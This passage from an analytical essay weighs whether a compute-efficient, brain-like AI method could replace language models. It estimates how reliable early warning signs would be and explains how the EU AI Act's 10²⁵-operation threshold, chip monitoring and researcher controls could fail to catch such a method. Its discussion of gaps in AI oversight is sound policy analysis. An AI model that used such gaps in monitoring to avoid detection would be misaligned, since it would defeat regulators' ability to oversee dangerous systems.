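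These signs would also produce many false alarms, because many niche methods beat a few benchmarks. Suppose one niche method in a thousand is the kind Byrnes fears, and an early sign appears for 90 percent of those methods and 5 percent of the others. Seeing the sign raises the probability that a method is the feared kind from 0.1 percent to only 1.8 percent. A positive result on a second, independent test of the same accuracy would raise it to about 25 percent, and on a third to about 85 percent. Real tests would overlap and so add less, but early signs would still be useful for deciding which methods deserve a larger trial.

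Observers who sort papers by their stated aims could also miss the most important one by filing it under safety research. Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability", though he thinks most of them are sincere.

Publishing a successful larger trial would be dangerous because more groups would start working on the method. An evaluator could instead report the result privately to a government, but then other scientists couldn't check whether the competing method was badly tuned or the test was contaminated.

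His prediction is hard to confirm before the event, because ten years with no sign of a shift would fit his view and the view that no such method exists equally well. Evidence against it could arrive much earlier. Language models might reach superintelligence by themselves, and he says people will find out "quite soon" whether they do. Weak versions of a brain-like method might be on sale for five years. Small experiments might show that human text makes such a method useful sooner, as Greenblatt expects.

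Byrnes's timeline is open-ended, so no date would prove him wrong, and the point at which he starts counting moves as language models improve. His prediction would be easier to judge if he named in advance a task and a maximum time between the first success at it and superintelligence. The task could be helping with alignment research, which he already lists among those he would count as impressive.

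### Where the signs stand

Language models show no general slowdown. Epoch's index was still rising in September 2026, and figures OpenAI published in November showed its pretraining improving faster since February than in the preceding years. The main exception is Naam's reading of flat results on real research tasks.

No alternative has matched language models at general work with far less data or computation. The closest results are on narrow problems, such as the very cheap rule-searching program that solved about 13 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. LeCun's company has reported large gains on simulated mazes, but it compared its planner with simpler versions of the same design, so the results don't show whether the planner improves faster than a transformer as data or computation increases.

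The closest thing to a sign of fast progress is Astra's two-month rise on ARC-AGI-3, which came from one of the largest AI companies. The evidence for a single winner is mixed. Companies keep more of their methods secret than Google did in 2017, and Sutskever's company hasn't disclosed its main idea, but open models are still only months behind the leaders.

The sign for alien goals has appeared only in games and similar closed problems. Even AlphaProof relied partly on human text.

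### What a compute threshold would miss

Governments look for dangerous AI partly by counting training operations, so they could miss a method that needs few operations, even if there were other signs of it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they pose a "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, dated July 2026, regulators presume that a model has the capabilities needed to qualify as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

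Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like AGI, 2×10²² operations, is 500 times below the threshold for the presumption. A human lifetime of learning, at Carlsmith's central figure, is ten times below it. Greenblatt's first version, at 10²⁷ operations, would be 100 times above it. But if the compute the method needs fell at the rates Barnett reports for language models, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, an equally able system would fall below the threshold within about one to four years.

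Most pressure to change the rule has come from the opposite problem. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting companies contest the presumption. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare many language model developers and leave Byrnes's system 5,000 times below it.

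The Act doesn't rely on the count alone. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can also change the threshold to reflect better algorithms. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies never release.

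These powers help only if the Commission knows where to look. It sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A small team with ten chips and no product would be unlikely to receive such a demand.

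The amount of training computation would be ambiguous for a system that keeps learning during use. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, one copy would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 copies would take less than four months. If the copies shared everything they learned, regulators would have to decide whether all their computation counted as training one model.

Critics also doubt fixed compute thresholds for ordinary language models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls, cites the researcher Hooker, who calls such thresholds shortsighted because the link between compute and risk keeps changing. Developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, or adapt an existing model using less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally.

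Some proposals would monitor the chips that run finished models, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that this has a similar weakness. As methods improve, running a highly capable system takes less computing power, so a monitor set to recognise today's systems would miss later ones.

Barnett considers a stricter plan in which governments would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training runs above a limit. He thinks control through chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, and Byrnes expects training to need something close to that little hardware. Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient paradigm speculative, but thinks its effect on such controls would be almost impossible to reverse.

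The value of capping the size of training runs therefore depends on the kind of method that appears. If the next improvements help mainly in large runs, as the transformer did, Forethought thinks a cap would work better than people have assumed, and governments would have less reason to restrict research. It is more sceptical of plans that let training runs grow while holding back new algorithms. *AI 2040*, for example, would let runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. At that size, even a badly built version of a superior method might be obviously better than existing methods.

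If the new method needed little computing power, governments would have to monitor the research itself. Barnett discusses registering AI researchers, interviewing them regularly about their work, and restricting mainly research that increases AI's general abilities. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and states might not open classified laboratories to foreign inspectors.

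Byrnes thinks governments are unlikely to regulate people who publish toy models. He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and courts then struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. Barnett adds that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.
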